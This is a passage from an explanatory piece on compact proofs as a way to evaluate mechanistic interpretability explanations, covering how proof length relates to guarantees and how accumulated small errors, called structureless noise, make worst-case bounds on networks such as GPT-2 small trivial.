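Better descriptions also gave tighter guarantees among proofs of the same length. Some proofs treat attention as depending only on the size of the attended number. The closer this was to the truth in a network, the higher the guaranteed accuracy tended to be. In the group of proofs with the clearest trend, differences in how closely it held explained about 41% of the variation in the guarantee between networks.

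Proof length also partly addresses the problem of unrestricted maps. If a map does the calculation itself, a proof that uses the map has to include that calculation, so a contrived match shouldn't make the proof shorter.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations produced by any method, and cites two later papers, from 2024 and 2025, that use the approach. The guarantees from compact proofs also cover more than those in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, which apply to small regions around particular inputs. However, they concern the network's accuracy, so a guarantee of 95.3% can't predict which sequences the network will get wrong.

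### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle to using such proofs on larger networks is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. This is what the description leaves unexplained, and it has no pattern that would help show that the errors cancel.

In the maximum-finding networks, a product of four matrices determines how much attention each number gets. One simple pattern in this product, "larger numbers get more", is about 620 times stronger than the next. Replacing the whole product with that pattern causes only a small error. But computing the product takes a lot of computation, so the researchers also tried simplifying each of the four matrices before multiplying them. Each simplification caused only a small error, but the researchers didn't know how the errors combined, so their proof had to allow for the worst case. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude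 larger than the real error, which made the guaranteed accuracy trivial.

The same problem would arise in GPT-2 small. Suppose each of the 118 heads that the indirect object subcircuit leaves out entirely could shift the logit difference by 0.1 in either direction. In the worst case, the shifts would add up to 11.8, more than the subcircuit's average logit difference of 3.10, so a proof could not guarantee the answer on a typical prompt. If the shifts were independent and equally likely to go either way, their total would typically be only about 1.1, and the answer would usually stay the same. This example understates the difficulty of a proof because it ignores how later layers might amplify the shifts.

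Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in a real network. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with heuristic ones about typical cases, for example by presuming that errors are independent unless there is a reason to think otherwise. Incomplete descriptions would then allow useful predictions, but these predictions could fail on prompts where the errors reinforce each other.
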